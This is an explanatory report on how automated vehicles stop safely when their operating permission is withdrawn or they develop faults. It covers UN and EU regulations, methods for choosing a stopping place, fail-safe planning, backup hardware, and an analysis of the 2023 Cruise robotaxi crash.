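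The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member should start work on adopting all or part of the text in its national rules. A member that finds it cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing. The forum's vote therefore established the regulation but did not directly bind any manufacturer.

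The general standard is that an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of by meeting one numerical pass mark. For a safe stop, the manufacturer would have to explain why its chosen manoeuvre is safe enough on the roads where its vehicles drive.

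When a vehicle must stop itself depends partly on whether its driving system relies on a person. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes ADSF-1 features, which need a "fallback user" who can resume driving, from ADSF-2 features, which do not. An ADSF-1 vehicle must stop itself if the fallback user is missing or does not respond.

A British working paper of September 2026, catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, gives a longer list of reasons for entering a mitigated risk condition, including collisions, faults, departure from the ODD, failed handovers and "remote termination". Remote termination comes closest to a revocation, but the paper lists open questions about the rules and has no legal force.

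Some older accounts of the UN fallback requirements may be wrong, because the working party changed them between the April draft and the June version, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Deceleration was also added late. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarizes amendments proposed in May, lists a value of 4 m/s² in an annex table of the Global Technical Regulation, alongside a fallback to a mitigated risk condition. The working party adopted a revised version of those amendments later that month.

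In September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a further change, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An ADSF-1 vehicle would have to stop itself whenever too little time remained for a safe handover, or when it could not complete one. This would matter if permission were revoked urgently, because the car could not meet a sudden deadline by handing control to someone who was not ready to drive.

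### Where the stopped vehicle may end up

According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but largely leave the manufacturer to decide how it gets there and where it stops. The guidance describes this condition as a fully stopped vehicle with its parking brake on and possibly its hazard lights flashing. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to stopping in the nearest parking spot.

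The guidance is still a proposal. It was on the forum's agenda for November 2026, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027. The guidance does not rank these places by preference, so a manufacturer could cite it to justify stopping in a lane as easily as stopping in a parking space.

According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International proposed firmer wording in April 2026 that would not allow ADSF-2 vehicles to meet a lower standard. After leaving the ODD, both types of vehicle would have to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. In September, Canada proposed requiring the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. That would help an investigator question why the system chose a live lane when a shoulder was available.

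The experts have not settled how to treat a stop that causes a crash. In July they removed text about the chosen stopping place from their guidance on failed stops and agreed to later study cases in which that place contributed to a collision. A new working group will take over the UN rules. It will first meet in The Hague in December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

The standard ISO 23793-1, published in 2024, gives more exact terms for the simplest manoeuvres. In a straight stop, the vehicle brakes without steering to follow the lane. In an in-lane stop, it also steers, so it can stay in its lane around a bend.

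The difference can be large even at moderate speed. A vehicle that travels a distance d in a straight line from the start of a bend of radius R ends up roughly d²/2R to the side of its intended path. From 60 km/h at 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 35 metres. On a bend with a radius of 300 metres, the sideways error is

35²/(2 × 300) = about 2 metres.

A 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so a straight stop would leave it partly in the next lane or off the road. Such a stop is acceptable only as a last resort when the steering control has failed, and withdrawing permission does not cause that failure.

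### Lost communication

A lease requires a car to react when it receives no signal, so the rules most similar to an expiry rule are those on lost communication. German law already requires a driverless vehicle to stop itself if its radio link to the technical supervisor fails. At the UN, a British paper of October 2026 suggests possible new requirements for an ADS that does not receive expected remote support, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN may therefore add such a provision to its rules, but probably not soon.

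China is preparing a national regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that it would build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions. A Chinese operator could base a lease on those additions if they require a vehicle to stop after losing contact for a stated time. Otherwise, China's rules will have the same gap as the UN provisions.

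Even a strict rule on lost communication would not cover every withdrawal of permission. If a car received the withdrawal message over a working connection, the rule would not apply because no communication had been lost.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What starts the stop | Deceleration | Place | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | ODD boundary, disabling failure, collision, passenger request | Aim for no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure | Safest possible, given traffic and road | To passengers and other road users, for example hazard lights |
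| EU valet parking rules of 2026 | As above, plus recognised misuse or damage | As above | As above | As above |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No response to a transition demand, or a severe failure | Normally no more than 4 m/s² | Own lane, or another lane or shoulder if the system can change lanes | Hazard lights |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Includes a missing or unresponsive fallback user; a British paper also lists collisions, faults, ODD exits and remote termination | 4 m/s² in an annex table of the Global Technical Regulation | Left largely to the manufacturer | Hazard lights suggested in proposed guidance |

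The valet parking rules apply in addition to the general European ones, which is why most of their entries are the same.

### Whether withdrawn permission counts as a trigger

Under the European rules, the most promising route is for the manufacturer to make a valid permission one of the conditions in the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer decides what those conditions are, and the European Commission's definition of an ODD covers conditions "including, but not limited to" weather, geography and time of day.

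Existing duties would then require the ADS to check for the lease before starting, detect when it was no longer valid and carry out an MRM when it ended. The ADS would also have to anticipate the expiry, as it does the edge of its service area, so the car could start looking for a stopping place early. Since the Commission requires the ADS to perform the MRM on reaching the boundary, the approval rules would also give the ADS a basis for continuing to drive until the car had stopped.

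A cancelled permit doesn't change what the system can do, which weakens this reading. An approval authority could object that a lease belongs in the operator's terms of service, and a manufacturer that didn't want the condition could leave it out.

A remote operator's request for an MRM avoids the problem of definition, because the European rules don't restrict the reasons for the request. But the Commission sets out this power in a definition, and a vehicle needs a remote operator only if its safety concept includes one. The request also has to reach the car, whereas a lease included in the ODD would expire without any message.

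The Commission defines a failure as the end of a component's intended behaviour because of a fault. Permission can be withdrawn without any fault, so a missing permission should not be treated as a failure.

Under Regulation No. 157, a known expiry would be a planned event that leads to a transition demand, so the minimum risk manoeuvre would follow only if the driver did not take over.

Remote termination may eventually become a direct trigger for a stop under the new UN rules. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft of Regulation No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The British paper of October describes it as disabling ADS features until somebody rescinds the command. That resembles an indefinite revocation, and it would stop the car from setting off again just because its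 self-checks had succeeded.

As with a manufacturer's command, the car would have to stop before automated driving was disabled. Remote termination also depends on the car receiving a message, so it does not replace an expiry date that the car can check itself.

An EU member state could use its power over road access to require both an expiry date and a remote stop command. It could admit only driverless vehicles whose manufacturers had made a valid lease an ODD condition and whose operators could request an MRM remotely.

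## How the vehicle chooses a stopping place and drives to it

European rules require an ADS to stop in the "safest possible place" but do not specify one, so the vehicle's software has to find it while the car is moving. *Safe Stop Trajectory Planning for Highly Automated Vehicles* points out that a safe stop, unlike an ordinary route, has no set destination, because the vehicle only has to reach a standstill, preferably outside the active lanes. The software therefore has to compare several possible stops, and the best one depends on whether the car has a fault or has merely lost its permission.

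### From the order to the standstill

No regulation prescribes the following sequence. It combines steps from several research designs, and a manufacturer could arrange them differently.

1. Assess: the software checks which sensors, brakes, steering motors, power supplies and computers still work, and how hard the car can brake on this road surface.
2. List: it uses the map and the sensors to list possible stopping places, such as the current lane, the shoulder, lay-bys, side streets and exits.
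3. Discard: it removes places that are blocked, illegal or out of reach.
4. Score: for each remaining place, it estimates the risk of driving there and the risk of standing there until help arrives.
5. Plan: it computes a path and a speed profile to the best place and checks both against the possible movements of other road users.
6. Drive: the car signals, changes lane when there is a gap, and brakes.
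7. Secure: the car applies the parking brake, keeps its hazard lights on and reports its position to the operator.

The software repeats steps 1 to 5 throughout the drive, so it can switch to the next-best place if a lorry pulls into the one it has chosen. Other road users see only the later steps, which *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists as slowing down, pulling over to the kerb, stopping and switching on hazard signals.

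*Clothoid Curve-based Emergency-Stopping Path Planning with Adaptive Potential Field for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which includes a design for expressways, gives three tests that a stopping place must pass. The place must be outside any area an obstacle might move into, it must not be in a restricted region, and the car must have enough distance and time to brake before reaching it.

Suppose a car loses its permission at 80 km/h on a motorway without a shoulder. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 62 metres to stop. The software might sort the places ahead as follows.

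| Place | Distance ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lay-by | 40 m | Discard: too close for ordinary braking |
| Current lane | 62 m | Keep |
| Second lay-by | 600 m | Discard: a parked lorry fills it |
| Access road for maintenance crews | 900 m | Discard: closed to traffic |
| Motorway exit | 1.5 km | Keep |

Braking immediately is always an option, but it isn't always safe. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) examines a car that brakes as hard as it can while turning at a junction, with another vehicle coming straight towards it. The car could stop halfway through the turn, in the other vehicle's path. The paper works out the conditions under which the stop is safe and proposes a catalogue of manoeuvres, each with a condition proven to make it safe. The software would choose by preference among the manoeuvres whose conditions hold at that moment.

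*Safe Stop Trajectory Planning* shows that dynamic programming, which builds the best overall path from the best solutions to smaller parts of the problem, can solve the safe-stop problem, but not fast enough for a moving car. The paper's practical alternative is to choose from a set of paths that engineers have computed in advance. A simulation showed that this works in principle, but the paper does not report a road test.

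When permission is revoked for a whole fleet, several cars may choose the same lay-by. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that a shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles from one fleet. A control centre could assign each car a different place, but a car that couldn't reach the centre would still have to choose its own.

### Why the shoulder usually ranks above the lane

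To score a place, the software needs a measure of risk. Karakaya uses the definition in the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Planning software can express this as

R = P × S,

where P is the probability of a collision and S its severity on a scale from 0 to 1.

One way to estimate severity is from the sudden change in speed that a collision causes. If a vehicle of mass M travelling at speed v hits a stationary car of mass m from behind, the car's speed changes by about

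v × M/(m + M).

If a car is hit at 100 km/h by another of equal mass, its velocity changes by 50 km/h. If an 18-tonne lorry hits a 2-tonne car at that speed, the car's velocity changes by 90 km/h. On a street where traffic moves at 30 km/h, a collision between two cars of equal mass changes the struck car's velocity by only 15 km/h. Stopping in the lane is therefore much more acceptable in a town than on a motorway.

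Karakaya also tested how well human drivers cope when an automated vehicle ahead of them stops. In a driving simulator, 35 participants followed automated vehicles that stopped on the shoulder, stopped in their own lane or swerved left around an obstacle, which represented an occupant taking over. Each participant first drove through an easy and a critical situation, which Karakaya used as a personal scale for judging how well they controlled the later ones. Participants coped best with a stop on the shoulder and worst with a stop in the lane.

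In a video survey of car occupants' preferences, 49 participants watched 14 manoeuvres on a three-lane motorway. They generally preferred changing lanes to stopping, but chose the shoulder when asked where the car should come to rest. When the automated car was in the right-hand lane, only about 12 per cent wanted it to stop there.

This preference led to collisions in the next study. Karakaya put 56 people in a moving simulator, where an automated car twice performed an MRM because of an obstacle ahead. One group could take over at any time. For the other group, the software ignored the pedals, but participants could still turn the steering wheel by force. About 64 per cent of all participants intervened at least once, mostly to overtake the obstacle on the left, and four collided with approaching traffic. The group with blocked pedals had more dangerous events in total, partly because people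 who forced the car into the next lane could not accelerate or brake once there.

In another simulator study with 36 participants, a head-up display recommended what to do. About 73 per cent still intervened in at least one of two scenarios. But when other vehicles occupied the lane to the left, only 21 per cent tried to move into it with the recommendations, compared with 70 per cent without them.

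Karakaya used these results to develop a "Transition Protocol", a flowchart for a car with a driver on board that meets an unexpected obstacle while in the right-hand lane of a motorway. If the lane to the left is free, the car announces its manoeuvre, recommends passing on that side and gives the driver five seconds to take over. If the driver does nothing, the car blocks the controls where possible and stops on the shoulder, or in its lane if there is no usable shoulder. If the lane to the left is occupied and the car can block the controls, it doesn't ask the driver to take over. If it can't block them, it warns the driver that the lane is occupied and recommends a safer action.

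The evidence is strongest for the conditions Karakaya tested, a motorway by day in good weather and light traffic. All participants held German driving licences, and their average age in every study was below 30. Each stop also had a visible obstacle, which gave people a reason to drive around it. If permission expired on an open road, people might be less inclined to intervene, or they might intervene because the stop seemed pointless. Passengers' preferences matter less in a robotaxi without a driver's controls, but the finding about traffic behind the vehicle still applies.

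### Stop now or drive to the exit

On the motorway described earlier, the software must choose between stopping in the current lane and driving to an exit 1.5 kilometres away. The following calculation illustrates this choice with invented risk rates, because the research on stopping manoeuvres doesn't include measured ones.

Let r₁ be the risk per second of driving on, r₂ the risk per second of standing in the lane, and r₃ the risk per second of standing at the exit. Each rate accounts for both probability and severity. Suppose recovery takes 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) wherever the car stops. At 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), the drive to the exit takes about 68 seconds.

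The total risk of stopping in the lane is

1,800 × r₂.

The total risk of driving to the exit and waiting there is

67.5 × r₁ + 1,800 × r₃.

Driving on is better if the second total is smaller, which means

r₁ < (1,800/67.5) × (r₂ − r₃),

or about 27 × (r₂ − r₃). The factor is large because the drive lasts about a minute and the wait lasts half an hour.

Suppose standing at the exit carries 1 unit of risk per second and standing in the lane carries 21. The difference is 20, so driving on to the exit is better as long as driving carries less than about 533 units of risk per second.

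| State of the car | Risk per second of driving on | Total if it stops in the lane | Total if it drives to the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 37,800 | 2,138 |
| One of several cameras lost | 100 | 37,800 | 8,550 |
| Sensors or brakes failing | 1,000 | 37,800 | 69,300 |

Stopping in the lane is almost 18 times as risky as driving on for the car without faults, but only slightly more than half as risky for the car with failing sensors or brakes.

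The choice also depends on how soon help can arrive. If a recovery crew could remove the car within five minutes, the factor would fall from 27 to 4.4, and driving on would be the better choice only if it carried less than 89 units of risk per second. The car with the lost camera should then stop in the lane, but it should drive on if help is half an hour away. The software needs a realistic estimate of the waiting time, which the operator can give better than the car can.

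A failing car may also break down before it reaches the exit and end up standing in the lane anyway. If the probability of this is p, the benefit of driving on shrinks, and the condition becomes approximately

r₁ < 27 × (1 − p) × (r₂ − r₃).

If the car has an even chance of reaching the exit, the factor falls to about 13. The formula still assumes that the car would stop in the lane under control. Losing steering at 80 km/h could be much more dangerous, so the software should add the risk of a resulting crash to r₁.

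### A healthy car can choose a better place

As the example shows, withdrawal of permission and technical failure call for different stops. A car whose permission has expired normally has no technical fault, so it can pass a poor stopping place to reach a better one and slow down gently. According to Karakaya's summary, the eleven companies' 2019 white paper distinguishes a "comfort stop" from a faster "safe stop" after severe failures and an "emergency stop" after rare, still more serious ones. Withdrawal of permission usually justifies only a comfort stop.

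After a fault, the software has to recalculate which stopping places the car can reach. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a car's shortest stopping distance depends on the available brake pressure and the state of its tyres. A car travelling at 80 km/h needs 62 metres to stop if it can brake at 4 m/s², but 123 metres if a fault limits it to 2 m/s². The faulty car could not stop in a lay-by 100 metres ahead, though a healthy one could. The paper uses the example of a pedestrian crossing to show that designers must specify the distance and speed at which a car can no longer guarantee people's safety and can only reduce the harm.

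Kröger and Brettin compiled nearly 30 reasons for an MRM and sorted them into failures within the ODD, ODD limits and events the designers did not consider. They do not list expired or revoked permission by name, though an item called "temporary external specifications" might cover it. They consider a shoulder the least risky stopping place in most cases and a motorway lane usually unsafe. They also suggest driving a little further if the vehicle can then stop somewhere more acceptable, even though the manoeuvre takes longer.

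However, a regulator may withdraw permission because the ADS drives badly, as the California DMV did for freeways after Waymo's cars entered construction zones. Such a car's sensors and brakes may all pass their self-checks, but driving another 1.5 kilometres could be dangerous if the route leads through roadworks. Its diagnostics can't detect this danger, so the withdrawal message should include a reason that the software can use when it scores stopping places.

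The table suggests how the reason could guide the choice.

| Reason for the stop | What the car can rely on | Sensible stopping place |
|---|---|---|
| Permit or insurance expires | All its systems | An exit or a parking space |
| No lease renewal and no reason given | All its systems, as far as it can tell | The nearest suitable place outside the lanes |
| Known weakness at roadworks | Its systems, except near roadworks | The nearest suitable place that avoids roadworks |
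| Loss of some sensors | The remaining sensors, at reduced speed | A nearby shoulder or lay-by |
| Failing brakes or steering | Whatever still works | Wherever it can stop soonest under control |

Even a healthy car should not search indefinitely. The drive to the exit, including braking, takes about 70 seconds. The earlier lease calculation allowed 30 seconds for the manoeuvre, and allowing 70 would raise the longest revocation latency from 92 seconds to 132. An operator that had promised 92 seconds would have to rule out the exit, shorten the lease or start the manoeuvre earlier. The software should therefore apply the time limit in step 3, when it discards places the car cannot reach before its authority to drive runs out.

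### Keeping a stop ready at every moment

In fail-safe planning, the software plans a stop before anyone orders one and continually updates the plan during normal driving, whereas the sequence described so far starts when the order to stop arrives.

Pek and Althoff developed one such method in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The normal planning software proposes a path based on what other road users will most likely do. A separate program then calculates every position those road users could legally reach in the next few seconds. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid a collision. From there, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency path that ends in a safe state.

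The car may follow the proposed path only if the program has found and verified an emergency path. If the program can't find a new emergency path, the car follows the one verified in the previous planning cycle. Because the car starts from a standstill, which counts as safe, these rules ensure that it always has a safe plan. It can return to normal driving as soon as the program verifies a new path.

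The emergency path doesn't always have to end in a standstill. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) calls a complete stop at the end of every plan overly restrictive and requires only a final state from which the car could brake without a collision. One example is following another vehicle at a safe distance. If the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car behind, Pek and Althoff calculate that distance as

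d = v²/2a − u²/2b + vδ.

Here v and a are the speed and braking deceleration of the car behind, u and b are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ is the delay before the car behind brakes. If both travel at 50 km/h, the car behind brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.3 seconds and the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the distance is

24.1 − 12.1 + 4.2 = about 16 metres.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they replaced the normal planner with a program that drove at random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in the lane. The fail-safe software stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. In other tests, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that had cut in, and changed lanes to avoid a foam pedestrian before braking to a standstill. The BMW avoided a collision in every experiment, but the scenes were simple and its speed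 never exceeded about 54 km/h.

A human driver was recorded on a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich, and the checks were run afterwards to see how often the method would interfere in real traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, the software verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations, or 98.36 per cent. The other 101, roughly 23 seconds of a drive of about 23 minutes, would have triggered an emergency path.

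Nearly half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the human driver was following too closely. Most of the unjustified ones occurred because the software lacked the right-of-way rules at a junction. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 per cent. Prediction and planning took about 36 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels half a metre.

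The software can make such interventions rarer by planning a harsher emergency stop, because a gentle stop needs more free road and so fails verification more often. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this as a trade-off between the comfort of the emergency manoeuvre and the likelihood of having to use it. If verification fails, the paper's planner first adjusts the car's acceleration gradually towards that of the emergency path, and switches fully to that path only if the adjustment doesn't help.

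Hidden vehicles also affect how the car drives before a stop. The motion planner for city driving in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) assumes that a vehicle it can't yet detect may be about to break the traffic rules. It makes the car approach a junction slowly enough to stop before the area where the two vehicles could collide, and lifts this restriction once it has detected a vehicle slowing down to give way.

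When the car stays in its own lane, Pek and Althoff's fail-safe planning does not account for the vehicles behind it, because traffic law requires those drivers to keep a safe distance. It guarantees that the car does not cause an accident as long as others obey the rules, but a distracted driver could still hit a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane. A verified emergency path is therefore minimum protection, and the software still has to look for a stopping place outside the lanes.

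### Compared with planning after the order

If the software plans a stop only when the order to stop arrives, normal driving needs less computation and the car makes no unnecessary emergency manoeuvres. But the car keeps moving while the software plans. The software may also find that no safe stop exists, for instance because the car is already too close to the vehicle ahead. After a fault, the computer that should make the plan may itself have failed.

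That computer still works after permission is withdrawn, so the best approach combines the two methods. The car always has a verified emergency path, which protects it during the first seconds after the order. Meanwhile, the software searches for a lay-by or an exit and plans the longer drive there, keeping a new emergency path ready at every step. Keeping a list of the next few stopping places during the trip can shorten the search.

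A separate fail-safe program is also useful when an authority has lost confidence in the normal planner. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) reports that, in urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, a car executed only safe trajectories even though its normal planner did not account for other road users. An operator might therefore revoke permission for the normal planner and still rely on the fail-safe program to stop the car. That would not work if the fault lay in sensors or recognition software that both programs share, because the fail-safe program could then verify a path into a closed lane that had gone undetected.

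### Backup brakes, steering, power and computing

A stopping plan is useful only if the car can still carry it out after something has broken. *A System's Perspective* discusses brakes that engage when they lose their control signal, which stop the car wherever it is. To reach a shoulder, the car needs a second way to apply the brakes gradually and a second steering motor or circuit.

Backup power has to last through the wait as well as the manoeuvre. Suppose that the computers, sensors, steering and brakes together draw 2 kilowatts. A 75-second manoeuvre then uses

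2,000 × 75 = 150,000 joules,

or about 42 watt-hours, which is less than a tenth of what a 12-volt, 60-amp-hour car battery nominally stores. The battery also has to deliver short peaks when the steering or brakes work hard, and then run the hazard lights, the doors and the link to the operator for another half-hour.

Two identical backups can fail for the same reason. If each of two power supplies fails once in 1,000 trips and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million trips. But if one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared connector, the car loses all power about once in 100,000 trips. Kröger and Brettin therefore recommend diversity as well as duplication. They cite nuclear power stations, where operators found that they needed emergency generators of different designs, not just more of them. In a car, this could mean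 combining cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and using different algorithms that check one another.

Computing needs a similar division. Karakaya describes architectures in which a separate system with its own perception continually calculates the path and destination of an MRM. If all perception fails, the car can still follow the last path it calculated, but only briefly, because other vehicles will soon have moved. *Realtime Global optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2020) addresses arbitrary electrical and electronic failures with an algorithm that finds the best overall decision for each planning step in real time.

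Some component also has to decide when to switch from normal driving to the stop. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes a supervisor that chooses between the normal planners and a safe-stop planner. The paper uses formal verification, which checks a design mathematically against its requirements. The supervisor starts the safe stop when the conditions for normal operation no longer hold, for example after a system failure. An engineer could add a valid lease to those conditions, so that an expired lease would trigger the same switch as a fault. As in the earlier lease design, the safe-stop planner would run without checking the lease.

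### Remote driving only where the vehicle can stop itself

A remote driver could steer the car to safety when its own software can't, but would be an unreliable substitute for some of this equipment because the radio link can fail. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its ODD. A remote operator starts guiding it through, but the connection fails halfway. The vehicle is then without its remote operator in a place where the ADS wasn't designed to drive.

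The simplest response is to brake in a straight line. In earlier work, several members of the same team simulated this on a city street with another vehicle following, and varied the deceleration and reaction time. They concluded that, under their assumptions, straight-line braking can be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues add that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called an MRM if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings, even if it happens to end well.

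Brettin and colleagues propose limiting remote driving to places and conditions in which the vehicle can still perform an adequate MRM on its own, using a dedicated system. Companies now choose areas for remote driving mainly by the quality of the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues argue that this is a poor basis for safety because nobody can guarantee a reliable enough connection. If the vehicle can always stop itself, losing the connection ends the trip but does not create an uncontrolled situation.

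This could exclude the places where remote help is most useful, such as a construction site that the ADS cannot handle alone. But stopping requires less ability than driving through, so a dedicated MRM system could work in some places outside the normal ODD. For example, a vehicle moving at 10 km/h may be unable to tell which line of cones marks its lane but still able to detect that the next 5 metres are clear.

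The link could fail at any moment during the 72 seconds it takes to cross a 200-metre construction site at 10 km/h. The vehicle would therefore need a verified stop ready along the whole route, as in fail-safe planning, and should not enter a narrow section where the only available stop would block an emergency exit.

Kröger and Brettin consider extending the same principle to automated driving. They suggest that a vehicle should probably not drive on a stretch of road where an MRM would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if the ADS can handle the stretch. An operator that grants revocable permission would then need to check a route for stopping places before granting a lease. A long bridge without a shoulder might be unsuitable even if the vehicle could easily drive across it, because the operator could not withdraw permission there without stopping the vehicle in a traffic lane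 or letting it drive to the far end.

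## When stopping or pulling over causes harm

A stopped car can block an ambulance, be hit from behind or end up on top of someone who has fallen in front of it. If someone is under the car, pulling over to the roadside can make the injury worse. The stopping methods described so far suit a car that is driving normally when its permission ends and can find a free place to stop. Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan caused trouble in other circumstances. One had just hit somebody, and in other cases many cars stopped at the same time.

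### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

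Cruise (2024) published an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two into a single sequence of events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
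| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software registers a malfunction and begins a second stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

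The robotaxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres (20 feet) at up to 12 km/h.

Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane, to avoid her completely. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, because the car had tracked her into the Nissan's path without slowing down. Exponent and Koopman agree about what happened after the impact, and Exponent acknowledges that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

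### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software determined the car's response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car would pull over out of traffic after many collisions and stay where it was after others.

In this case the software wrongly registered a side impact. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors that supplied the collision detector picked up only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The supposed side impact triggered a stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal collision.

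The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed there. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a stopping place, and the car drove on.

The car moved the second time because the software had the wrong position for the woman it had hit, not because it failed to recognise a human being. After a collision, the software treated every object as a person unless it was a vehicle or similarly large, so its rules counted her as a person.

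A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The dragging ended only because her body's resistance made the wheels turn at different speeds, which the software registered as a malfunction. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

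Exponent found no hardware or software failure that contributed to the crash, so the car was in good condition by the criteria used for choosing a stopping place. Cruise had already linked the type of stop to the car's condition, using a scale of five degraded states. At the third, the car could still pull over to the side of the road. At the fifth, it had lost its main driving functions and would stop in its lane. The scale was based on what the car could still do and did not take into account whether someone was lying underneath it.

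Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, and developed an update. It said a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October, but did not explain in the recall filing how the new software recognises such a collision. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and planned to install it in the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service, but the fleet never resumed service after the permit suspension described earlier.

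Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is not very rare for a large fleet. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would have one such collision somewhere between every 105 days and about every three years.

### Checking that it is safe to move

Before pulling over, a car needs to check that it is safe to move, in a separate step from choosing where to go. Koopman argues that, at the very least, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car. A planner that checks only for a clear path to the kerb can miss someone who is already behind the front bumper.

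After an impact, the software could apply the following rules, which extend Koopman's argument.

1. Stay still by default, even if the car is in a traffic lane.
2. Account for every person the sensors were tracking before the impact. If one has disappeared, assume that they are under the car or touching it.
3. Inspect the areas next to and beneath the car, where roof-mounted sensors may see little, or ask a remote operator or someone at the scene to do so.
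4. If the car then moves, do so at walking pace and stop at the first unexpected resistance.

The last rule would have shortened the dragging but not prevented it. The wheel spin came two seconds after the Cruise car moved off, and the car took another five seconds to stop.

The disadvantage of the first rule is that the car blocks the lane for longer. Let q be the probability that somebody is under the car and H the harm done by moving in that case. Let c be the extra risk per second of standing in the lane instead of at the roadside, and t the time needed for a check. Waiting is better if

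qH > ct, or q > ct/H.

In the earlier motorway example, waiting in the lane added 20 units of risk per second, so a one-minute check adds 1,200. Suppose that dragging a person causes 1 million units of harm, another invented figure. The check is then worthwhile if q is greater than 1,200/1,000,000, or about 1 in 830. After a collision with a person whom the car can no longer locate, q is surely much higher. The case for the check is stronger still in a city, where slower traffic makes waiting in the lane less dangerous.

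A remote operator may be able to help quickly. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One staff member saw the pedestrian on the bonnet, and another saw the car moving to the side. Koopman suggests that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified despite public pressure to keep the road clear. He thinks criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its car move so soon.

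European rules require a remote operator to make sure that nobody is close to a stopped car before asking it to move to a better place nearby. The same check would make sense when the car itself proposes to move after a collision.

Revocation latency ends when the car comes to a standstill, so staying still does not make revocation any slower. If an operator withdraws permission just after a crash, a car that has stopped has already complied. An order to pull over should not make the car move again until it has passed the safety check. There will be exceptions, such as a car stopped on a railway crossing, but a stop in a lane should not always count as an unfinished pullover.

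### Help from people at the scene

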